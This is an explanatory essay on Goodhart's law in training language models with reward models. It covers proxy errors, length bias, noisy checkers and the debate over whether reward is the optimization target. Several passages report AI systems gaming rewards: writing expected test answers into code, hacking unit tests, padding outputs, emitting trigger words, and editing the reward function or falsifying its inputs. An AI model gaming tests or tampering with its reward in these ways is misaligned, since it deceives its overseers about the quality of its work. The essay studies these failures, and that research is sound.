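In knowledge distillation, a small model learns from a larger one. Ordinary training shows a language model which token came next in a text. Distillation also shows it the probability the larger model gave each possible next token, which carries more information. After "The cat sat on the", ordinary training might supply only "mat", while the larger model might give 40% to "mat", 20% to "floor" and so on.

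Pope cited an appendix to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher language models. By his account, it compares a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained directly on text with one of the same size distilled from a model with 7.1 billion. Turner and Pope argue that if gradient descent already found the lowest loss a network of that size could reach, distillation could not lower the training loss further. If distillation does lower it, then direct training missed better settings of those 1.4 billion parameters.

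This is good evidence against the claim that gradient descent finds global minima, but much weaker evidence about whether the solutions it finds exploit a proxy. A policy can do a lot of damage without reaching the proxy's maximum. In the earlier example of coverage and accuracy, a run that stopped at a proxy score of 9.6, short of the maximum of 10, would still produce summaries no better than the ones it started with.

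A higher-scoring policy that training misses might exploit the reward model more thoroughly, or it might write more useful summaries. Distillation shows only that a lower loss was possible than the one training reached, not how a model with that lower loss would behave. The setting also differs, because the Gopher models learned to predict a fixed body of text, whereas the summarizer learns from its own samples.

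Distillation also gives some support to the opposing view. The distilled model has the same number of parameters as the directly trained one but performs better because it had better training signals, so size was not what limited the directly trained model. Any protection that comes from gradient descent's failure to find the best solution may therefore shrink as developers improve their training methods.

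### Later criticism and Turner's restatement

*When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a question on an online forum, grew out of a dispute between Turner and the writer Gwern, who argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do target reward. A common example is AlphaZero, a board-game program that searches ahead for moves that lead to a win. Critics also argue that a policy-gradient method, though it has no model of the game being played, can produce a network that has learned one and uses it to plan for reward. For example, if the rewarded option in a game sometimes switches, the network may learn to infer a switch from a run of failures and change its choice.

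*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) accepts narrower versions of Turner's claims but argues that researchers themselves select for reward. That selection can favor a rare flaw. If a team does 100 separate runs, each with a 1% chance of sampling the one-in-a-billion string, the chance that at least one run samples it is about 63%. If that run then learns the string, it will have the highest proxy score, and the team may well choose it for release.

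Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay favourably, later worried that readers would take his review to mean that reward-seeking was unlikely. He considers various forms of it very likely, and regards the hacking of unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a real example. He still holds that models are not reward-seekers by definition, so anyone who predicts that a model will seek reward needs an argument.

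In December 2025, after many people had asked whether reward hacking in language models had proved him wrong, Turner distinguished two kinds of reward hacking. In "reward optimization", a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that computes it. In "specification gaming", a model finds an unintended way to produce outputs that score well, such as writing the expected answers to the unit tests into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner thinks that nearly all the reward hacking observed so far is specification gaming, and that his essay was only about reward optimization.

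He has withdrawn his 2022 argument that a system would not know about reward early in its training, so training would have no reward-seeking thoughts to reinforce. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Partly for this reason, he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, although he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary training. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This result is reassuring about tampering, but it provides little evidence about models that leave the reward function alone and exploit its errors through their outputs.

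Turner's restatement considerably narrows his disagreement with the selection view. That view predicts specification gaming, in which a policy scores well through the proxy's errors, and Turner describes such gaming as frequent in leading models. His remaining objection, as far as Goodhart failures are concerned, is that training learns from a limited set of samples and so misses some of the errors that a full search would find.

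### Where the views part

How much this limit protects the true goal depends partly on whether the proxy's errors are consistent or random. Suppose a grader overrates reassuring lines by 0.5 points every time. Over 1,000 updates, those errors add up to 500 points. If the grader overrates or underrates them by 0.5 points at random, with equal probability, the errors largely cancel, and the total is typically about 16 points in either direction. A reward model with fixed parameters gives the same summary the same score every time, so its errors persist until someone retrains it. On a third view, this persistence affects the outcome more than any property of gradient descent does.

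Even a persistent error does no harm unless training reaches it. Turner and Pope expect many errors to stay out of reach, while people who hold the selection view expect a long enough run to reach most of the errors that raise reward. The stock phrases show that training can reach one flaw and miss another that is equally rare. To predict which will happen in a real run, researchers would need to know how the reward model scores the outputs between the policy's usual ones and the flawed ones.

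Other limits might keep a policy from errors it could otherwise reach. Gradient descent may tend toward flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. Developers can also stop training early or penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. Such a limit protects the true goal only if it takes effect before the policy has learned to exploit the proxy, and a penalty too weak to change what the policy learns offers no protection.

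A limit that works in today's runs may also fail in larger ones. A run with ten billion samples instead of ten million should produce the one-in-a-billion string about ten times. *Physics of RL* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a toy model of reward-seeking reasoning. The less likely such reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the training tasks have to be before it dominates, but enough diversity can always make up for a lower starting probability. A commenter on *Physics of RL* suggests that reasoning about reward might also help a model explore and find effective strategies sooner. If so, the model would find some flaws after far fewer samples than their starting probabilities suggest.

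## Regressional and extremal Goodhart: noise in the proxy, and outputs where it fails

On the third view, the effect of optimizing a proxy depends mainly on the proxy's errors. If very large errors are rare enough, a team can optimize the proxy hard and still make progress toward the true goal, but if they are too common among the highest scores, further optimization undoes that progress.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turned this idea into theorems. They model the proxy U as the true goal V plus an error X (U = V + X), usually with X independent of V. They treat optimization as keeping only the outputs with the highest proxy scores, such as the top 1%, then the top 0.1%, and so on. At each stage they check whether U and V still correlate among the remaining outputs. Under the "weak" form of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls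 to zero and further optimization does nothing for the goal, while under the "strong" form it becomes negative and further optimization does harm.

### Thin tails and heavy tails

Which form applies depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. The probability falls extremely fast if errors are normally distributed, but slowly if they follow a power law. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error might make it only eight times less likely, however large it already is.

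Suppose a team keeps only summaries that score at least 10, and the errors follow the power law just described. Errors above any large value x then average 1.5x. A summary with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to be kept, so its error averages 15 and so does its score. A summary with a true value of 1 needs an error of only 9, so its error averages 13.5 and its score 14.5. Among the kept summaries, the worse ones tend to score higher, so the correlation becomes negative.

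Exponentially distributed errors are a borderline case. Errors above a threshold exceed it by the same average amount wherever the threshold is set, so both kinds of summary end up with the same average score and the correlation is zero. If V is limited to a fixed range, its average rises to a plateau. With power-law errors, V's average rises, then falls back to the average of unselected outputs. When V and X are both normal, the correlation shrinks very slowly and the average of V keeps rising.

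A proxy's error doesn't have to follow a power law to cause trouble. Suppose the true value of summaries is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Proxy A adds a normal error with standard deviation 1. Proxy B is exactly right, except that one summary in 10,000, good or bad, scores 10 points too high.

| Keep summaries that score above | Average true value, proxy A | Average true value, proxy B |
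|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.01 |

Across all summaries, proxy B's correlation with the true value is 0.995 and proxy A's is 0.71, so B is far better by any ordinary accuracy test. B is also better to select on, until selection is so strict that most of the selected summaries are errors. In this example, that happens at a cutoff score somewhere between 3 and 4. About one summary in 7,600 scores above 4.

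El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for power-law errors. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, a team should keep at least a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the outputs. That is nearly half of them at a correlation of 0.9, and 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough, and much too strict for proxy B, but it shows that even a high correlation guarantees little.

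### Errors that depend on quality

These results assume that a bad summary is as likely to get a large error as a good one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption in two cases.

In the first, V and X are normal and may be correlated. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance, with both averages at zero. The average true value of outputs with a proxy score of u is then

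E[V | U = u] = u (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Because this is a straight line, a proxy that is useful at low scores is still useful at high ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that whenever V varies more than X, the goal keeps rising even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores falls to zero. They call this case "benign".

In the second case, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when V is lowest. The average of V then falls towards its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only for this outcome, while El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it for any negative correlation. A thinner tail makes V fall faster, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. The link between the error and V matters more than the thickness of the tail, at least in this example.

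*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves for best-of-n that normally distributed errors can also do damage if their spread depends on quality. Suppose half of all summaries are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on good summaries and 1 on bad ones, perhaps because labelers compared few bad summaries. Among summaries that score above 1, about 76% are good. This falls to 50% above 2 and only about 2% above 3, because a very high score is then more likely to come from a bad summary with a large error than from a good summary with a smaller one.

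Error that is independent of quality could not have this effect, because a better summary would be at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold, so selection could not bring average quality below its starting point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this guarantee can fail when the error depends on quality. They construct a case in which the average of V falls without limit, although the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality.

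### Fresh noise and fixed errors

All these theorems describe selection, so they apply directly to best-of-n. Policy-gradient training differs because consistent errors add up over many updates, while random ones largely cancel.

Suppose each score includes a random error ε with an average of zero, drawn afresh each time and independent of the output. The expected policy gradient is

E[(V + ε − b) ∇log π] = E[(V − b) ∇log π] + E[ε] E[∇log π]

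and the last term is zero. Noise of this kind makes individual updates more erratic but does not change their average direction.

Best-of-n, by contrast, selects for fresh noise. If the policy writes one summary worth 1 and another worth 0, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1, the worse summary wins 24% of the time. If it writes 16 equally good summaries, the winner's score will be about 1.8 points too high on average, and the whole excess will tend to disappear when the winner is scored again.

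The reward can contain fresh noise each time an output is scored if a person rates outputs during training, or if a judge model's verdicts vary between runs. A trained reward model adds no fresh noise, because even labelers' random clicks become fixed errors once the model has fitted them. Training reinforces such an error whenever the policy produces an output it affects. A summarizer seldom writes the same 48 tokens twice, so an error confined to one text is rarely reinforced, and the errors that accumulate are mostly those shared by a whole style of summary.

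Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained two small language models on sums of decimal numbers, whose right answers are easy to compute, and corrupted the checker that gave the reward. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed final performance. The results were much worse when the checker accepted any output that contained a particular word.

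*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reports that a model trained with an accurate checker reached 85.6% correct. When using the word "Certainly" guaranteed a reward, accuracy stalled at 64.3%, and when the word was "python", it fell to 0.6%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

The two words had such different effects because different behaviour came with them. Models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly then did the sum properly, while those that learned to write "python" wrote something that looked like code and made up a result. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how common such behaviour was at the start and whether it went with right or wrong answers. This fits Turner and Pope's emphasis on what the policy samples.

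The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. In another test, the checker accepted answers that were close to the right one, and training stalled. When it accepted these near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it made fewer errors at first but training went worse, apparently because the errors now all pushed the model in the same direction.

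Consistent errors that reject good answers did less harm, because the models could learn to avoid triggering them. When the checker rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

### Where the result for fresh noise weakens

A checker that only passes or fails an output cannot make errors that average zero on each output, because a wrong verdict on a good answer can only lower its reward. Random errors of this kind shrink the signal instead. If the checker passes a fraction f of bad answers and fails a fraction g of good ones, the expected difference in reward between good and bad answers is

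J = 1 − f − g

times what it should be. With both error rates at 20%, J is 0.6 and learning is slower but still in the right direction. If J is negative, training favours bad answers. A team that knows the error rates can compensate, and Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a corrected reward whose policy gradient has the right average.

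Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. But another model in the same study collapsed when rewards were reversed for 30% of questions, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

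Part of the gap between theory and practice comes from two common features of training algorithms. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, scores several outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division gives extra weight to rare successes. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives a weight of √(n₋/n₊) for each rewarded output, where n₊ outputs in the group received the reward and n₋ did not. If the checker passes four outputs out of eight, each has a weight of 1. If all eight are bad and the checker passes one by mistake, that output has a weight of 2.6. On average, random mistakes still don't favour any particular bad output, but they make the updates noisier, especially on hard prompts where real successes are few.

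The other feature is clipping, PPO's limit (often 20%) on how far one batch can push an output's probability. Suppose an output's probability has already risen by 30% and its reward is a coin flip. Clipping removes the upward push from a favourable flip but leaves the downward push from an unfavourable one. On average, this pulls the policy back towards the one that generated the batch, even though the reward carries no information. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives this effect and notes that it vanishes while probabilities are within the clipping range, as they all are at the first update on each batch.

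The effect should therefore be small when clipping is rare, as it was in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. Noise still needs correcting when clipping is used. In a 50-step test on a small model, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) found that its correction helped both without clipping and with two common forms of it.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses reports that the Qwen-Math models improved on a mathematics test after training on random rewards. Some researchers attribute the improvement to clipping, while others suspect that the models had already seen the test problems and that training only brought out memorized answers.

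### Why regressional Goodhart alone predicts no decline

Gao and colleagues state regressional Goodhart as an identity. If V and X are independent and normal, then

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true goal. If the goal and the error both average zero and have equal variances, the share is one half, so a proxy score of 4 means an expected true value of 2. If the error's variance is three times the goal's, the share is a quarter, and the same score means an expected true value of 1.

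The share is always positive, so a higher proxy score means a higher expected true value. Gui and colleagues extend the result to any independent error with a log-concave distribution, a condition that covers normal and exponential tails but excludes heavy ones. If the true value falls while the proxy rises, the errors have heavy tails, the errors depend on the output, or something other than regressional Goodhart is causing the fall.

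### The 2022 measurement

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure such a decline carefully. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had 3 million to 3 billion. They used general instructions as prompts and kept a tenth of the 100,000 labeled pairs for testing. They optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using both PPO and best-of-n.

The labels contained no random noise, because the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred. All of the proxy's error in this experiment was therefore fixed error, caused by limits on what the proxy could learn from its data.

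In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to it in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R = d (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are positive numbers that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α measures how quickly optimization helps at first, and β measures how strongly the curve bends down.

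The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

This illustration uses β = 0.12 for both methods, with α = 0.6 for best-of-n and α = 0.36 for reinforcement learning. These are not the fitted values.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
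|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 0.75 (peak) | 0.63 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | | 0.89 (peak) |
| 403 | 20.1 | | 0 |

With these numbers, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples. It loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence at its peak, which would take about 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at just over seven times the KL divergence at its own peak.

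The curves describe the data but are not derived from a theory. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite. However, Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data only up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted results well up to n = 60,000.

They are also averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much messier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response that scored highest of 10 on one of the smaller proxies was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of "A sponge".

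### Why KL divergence cannot compare the two methods

Much of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning may have nothing to do with the reward, so the table may make the method look gentler than it is. Suppose the summarizer makes ten independent choices of style that affect neither U nor V, such as whether to write "can't" or "cannot", and takes each option half the time. If training happens to make it take the same option every time for all ten, the KL divergence rises by 10 × log 2, or 6.9 nats. That is more than the divergence of best-of-1,000, but the summaries' quality and scores don't change. In reinforcement learning, such incidental changes can build up from one update to the next. Best-of-n adds very little divergence of this kind, because it changes the distribution only by picking high-scoring summaries.

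When Gao and colleagues instead plotted the gold score against the proxy score, reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores than best-of-n but reached a higher peak gold score. So it is unclear whether training does more harm than selection for the same gain in proxy score.

### Which part of the curve is which variant

Gao and colleagues suggest that α reflects regressional Goodhart and β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart. The reasoning is simplest for best-of-n. If proxy scores are normal and n is large, the highest of n scores is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. The KL divergence is then close to log n, so the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d. If regressional Goodhart were the only problem, the gold score would be a constant share of the proxy score, so it too would grow in proportion to d. The difference between the two slopes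 would show how much of the optimization had selected for errors.

Gao and colleagues think the downward bend instead occurs because optimization takes the policy's responses outside the range on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are less reliable. They expect causal Goodhart to look much like the regressional kind in their data.

The division between α and β is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. A decline in the curve alone does not prove that the policy has reached outputs where the reward model fails, because heavy-tailed error can also bend the curve, even if it is independent of quality. For best-of-n, the depth of the decline is more informative, since independent error cannot take average quality below its starting point. Gao and colleagues' curves do go below it if extended far enough.

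Suppose a team stops k times during training to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that if α and β stay the same each time and the distances d add up, the final gold score rises by βd log k and the α term is unaffected. New comparisons would then help with extremal errors, because they cover the outputs the policy now produces, but would not change the regressional loss. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation, and they expect it to fail if k becomes too large.

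### Later measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer and larger models to study how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 billion to 4 billion, and their largest dataset contained 300,000 comparisons.

They begin with a simple model in which the true values of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, and it contains no information about any other. So even a perfect learner can do no better than find the best of those 2M, and the expected maximum of that many normal values grows like √log M. The KL budget K sets another limit of the same shape. Together they give

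gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget cannot raise this limit any further. With 65,000 comparisons, the number that Stiennon and colleagues collected, this happens at about 12 nats even if every response is relevant to every prompt. A real reward model can generalize from one response to similar ones, which this model leaves out, so 12 nats is not a safe limit for real training.

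In the experiments, the peak gold score closely followed the predicted √log M curve, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But for the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula remains uncertain. Under either formula, returns diminish steeply. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealized reweighting of sampled responses but did not train a policy, so their result applies to PPO only if training behaves similarly.

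Real reward models may not have errors of the damaging kind. Gui and colleagues looked for declines under best-of-n in 65 combinations of task and reward model, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following. Declines were rare and occurred only in coding. This is encouraging for moderate selection, but the data contained only 32 responses per prompt. They also prove that best-of-n is largely insensitive to the top fraction δ of scores until n is around 1/δ, so a test with 32 responses would probably miss a flaw like proxy B's, which affects one summary in 10,000.

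They also found a decline in a larger test, with 256 answers to each mathematics problem. When one reward model saw only the answers, accuracy fell once it had more than about four to choose from. At 256 answers, accuracy was about six percentage points below its peak. The same reward model showed no clear decline when it also saw the question.

The distribution of a proxy's errors changes as training changes the policy, and a fixed set of responses cannot reveal this. Gupta and Joshi cite one checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A measurement of the tail of a reward model's errors taken before training therefore applies only to the starting policy.

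## Causal and adversarial Goodhart: correlates without effect, and models that work against the grader

A proxy can also fail because its features correlate with quality without causing it. For example, length predicts summary quality in the comparison data, but it may stop doing so once training changes length directly and the model pads its summaries.

### Finding a long summary and making one longer

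The causal graph for the summarizer looks like this, where an arrow means that changing one thing changes the next:

```
In existing summaries:   quality ← key points → length → score
During training:         policy update → length → score
```

In the existing summaries, length and quality both depend on how many key points the writer included. A policy update can change length without adding a key point.

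Suppose each key point is worth 1 and takes 8 tokens to state, and each summary also contains some filler. The summaries in the comparison data average 3 key points and 8 tokens of filler, so their average length is 32 tokens. Key points vary with a standard deviation of 1 and filler, independently, with a standard deviation of 4 tokens. If both are normally distributed, the best prediction of true value from length L alone is

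E[V | L] = 3 + 0.1 (L − 32)

Suppose the reward model has learned exactly this formula.

| | Length | Score U | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average summary | 32 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Existing summaries that happen to have 40 tokens | 40 | 3.8 | 3.8 on average |
| Average summary with 8 more tokens of filler | 40 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Average summary with one more key point | 40 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Statisticians write the second row as E[V | L = 40] = 3.8 and the third as E[V | do(L = 40)] = 3.0, where "do" means that someone sets the length instead of observing it. The reward model's scores are accurate for the summaries it learned from but not for the padded one.

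Best-of-n stays close to the second row. It picks long summaries from a fixed policy, and if that policy writes like the people in the data, its long summaries do contain more information.

On-policy training begins in much the same way. In the first batch, the high-scoring summaries have more key points and more filler, and with these numbers four-fifths of their extra length comes from key points. But the updated policy generates the next batch. A Reddit post contains a limited number of key points, while the policy can always add filler, so later increases in length may consist mostly of filler. Training would then have broken the link between length and content that held in the comparison data. This is why training counts as an intervention even though each update only reweights samples.

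A reward model that counts key points directly will still use length, and so reward filler, unless its count is exact. Suppose the count has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best predictor then adds 0.83 points for a new key point stated in 8 tokens and 0.67 for 8 tokens of filler. If the error is about a third as large, the figures are 0.93 and 0.27.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention, because length lies on the path from the goal to the metric. They distinguish it from intervening on a shared cause. For example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skills raises pupils' scores on two different tests, but each score then predicts the other less well. In a third case, metric manipulation, the regulator sets the metric and changes nothing else.

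Length sometimes has value. The limitations section of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and sometimes ask for them. The fourth row of the table shows the same thing. A good reward model would still give longer summaries higher scores on average, but it wouldn't raise a score for extra length when the content stays the same.

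### How much of the reward gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's gain in reward came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to questions, compared by people. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues, each with a better and a worse reply that a language model was instructed to write.

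They sorted outputs into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. If training had improved content, scores should have risen within bands. They then reran PPO with a reward based only on how close an output came to a target length, and asked language models, as simulated annotators, to compare the new outputs with the starting model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
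|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that came from features other than length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate, because few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%. In both cases, most of PPO's gain on that dataset came from longer outputs.

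The last row is harder to interpret because the simulated annotators may themselves favour long answers, in which case the win rates partly measure the same bias. But Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight outputs from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. So training on length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and pushed the model towards fuller descriptions. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

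This complicates the simple graph, because a policy that needs more tokens may fill them with padding or substance, and the reward doesn't determine which. The experiment clearly shows that training raised the proxy through length. It is weaker evidence that true quality failed to rise, since no people judged the outputs.

The bias arose even though the data favored longer answers only slightly. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer agrees with the human label only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores for eight answers to the same question had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed the length rule. A reward model can rely more on a weak correlate that is easy to detect than on a stronger cause that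 is hard to detect.

They also tried balancing the data so that the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation with length but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers that were shorter than the starting model's and beat those of ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

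### Reward models with a causal correction

Balancing requires someone to name the misleading feature in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model designed to avoid this. The model splits its internal representation of a text into two parts and computes the score from only one, the "causal" part. A second network is trained to predict preferences from the other part, while the representation is adjusted to make that network fail. A compression penalty discourages the causal part from holding unneeded information, and another term requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

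They tested it with PPO on mathematics problems, where the share of correct final answers provides a direct measure of V.

| Reward model used in PPO | Familiar test sets | Five other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM, an earlier method | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM, an earlier method | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| Causal correction | 74.0% | 89.6% |

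The gain over the standard reward model is large, about six percentage points on both kinds of test, but GoalRM achieved most of it without a causal split. The collapse with InfoRM would have been hard to predict from the usual accuracy test. On the familiar test sets, InfoRM picked the better of two answers 66.1% of the time, against 67.9% for the standard reward model.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues added the false cue "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred dialogue replies and 20% of the rejected ones. They then tested each reward model on pairs where the phrase did not predict which reply was preferred. The standard model's accuracy dropped by 11.4 points and the corrected model's by 1.7.

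That is a good result, but the method's causal reasoning doesn't fully explain it. The planted phrase did predict preference in the training data, and the loss rewards the causal part for holding whatever predicts preference and penalizes the other part for holding it. The objective doesn't distinguish causes from other predictive features. The compression penalty may have helped by discarding weaker cues, in which case a stronger false cue could still end up in the causal part.

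Identifying causes generally requires data in which someone has changed one thing and kept the rest fixed. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to approximate such data. The language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The team also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the reward model learns not to prefer one for its length or polish.

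On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their best version scored 87.8%, against 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method. When each was used to choose the best of 32 answers, an AI judge preferred their version's choice in 45% of cases and the earlier method's in 22%. These tests involve selection from a fixed model, so they don't show what happens when a policy trains against the reward model.

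Correcting a reward model for one bias can also create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong and a correct answer to school mathematics problems. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or deliberately wordy (477 words). An older reward model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove length bias, penalized wordiness so much that they more often preferred the wrong answer. A policy trained on one of these newer models might leave out steps that a reader needs.

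Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each model's activations that separated wordy from concise correct answers, and subtracted it. In a best-of-64 test, this almost eliminated the link between length and score, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same approach failed for agreement with the user. The reward models favored a user's wrong suggestion on roughly 24% to 63% of questions they otherwise got right. Subtracting a direction for agreement also made them less likely to favor a user's correct suggestion. Agreement often indicates a good answer, so Fein and colleagues could not remove the misleading part of the signal without losing some of the useful part.

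### Changing the score without changing the output

A padded summary gets a high score without changing the reward model. An agent might instead interfere with the process that produces the score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) separate these two cases in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* using causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs with a square for each decision an agent makes, a diamond for each reward, and a circle for everything else. In the paper's notation, the reward is R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ is the set of parameters of the reward function the designers actually installed.

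| Failure | Path from decision to reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming the reward function | decision → output → reward | A summary contains filler that the reward model overrates |
| Tampering with the reward function | decision → Θ → reward | An agent edits the program that computes its score |
| Tampering with the input | decision → information about the state → reward | An agent falsifies the record that the reward function reads |

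Everitt and colleagues reserve "tampering" for the last two rows. In their running example, an agent pushes objects around a small grid and receives a point for each diamond in a goal area, minus a point for each rock. If the agent can also reach a switch that makes rocks count as diamonds, using it increases the reward without moving any diamonds.

In the diagrams, influencing something can help an agent obtain reward only if that thing lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. Without such a path, tampering cannot help, however capable the agent is. If there is a path, tampering might help, but the diagram alone doesn't establish that it would.

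The summarizer passes this check. The reward model's parameters stay fixed during the run and a summary is only text, so no arrow leads from the summary to Θ. If the team later collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model, the current summaries would influence the new Θ through the labelers. Even then, the update for each summary would use only that summary's own score. A coding agent with write access to the computer that runs its tests may not pass, because its actions could change both the test program and the files that program reads.

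Padding and tampering also need different remedies. Better comparisons would reduce the reward for padding but would not prevent tampering, because an agent could still gain by rewriting even a reward function that equaled V for every output. Cutting off the agent's access to the reward function would not stop padding.

### Three claims about an adversary

Adversarial Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, requires an agent with a goal of its own. When a pupil rather than the teacher alters the grades, the failure is adversarial and not just causal. The claim that training produces such failures may mean any of three things.

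**Training finds outputs that fool the grader, without any intent.** This requires only sampling and scoring. Examples are the arithmetic models that learned to write "python" and then make up a result, and the summarizer that padded its summaries. Such behavior doesn't meet the definition of adversarial Goodhart, because only the training team has a goal. Of the three claims, this one has by far the strongest evidence, because researchers can test it just by comparing U with V.

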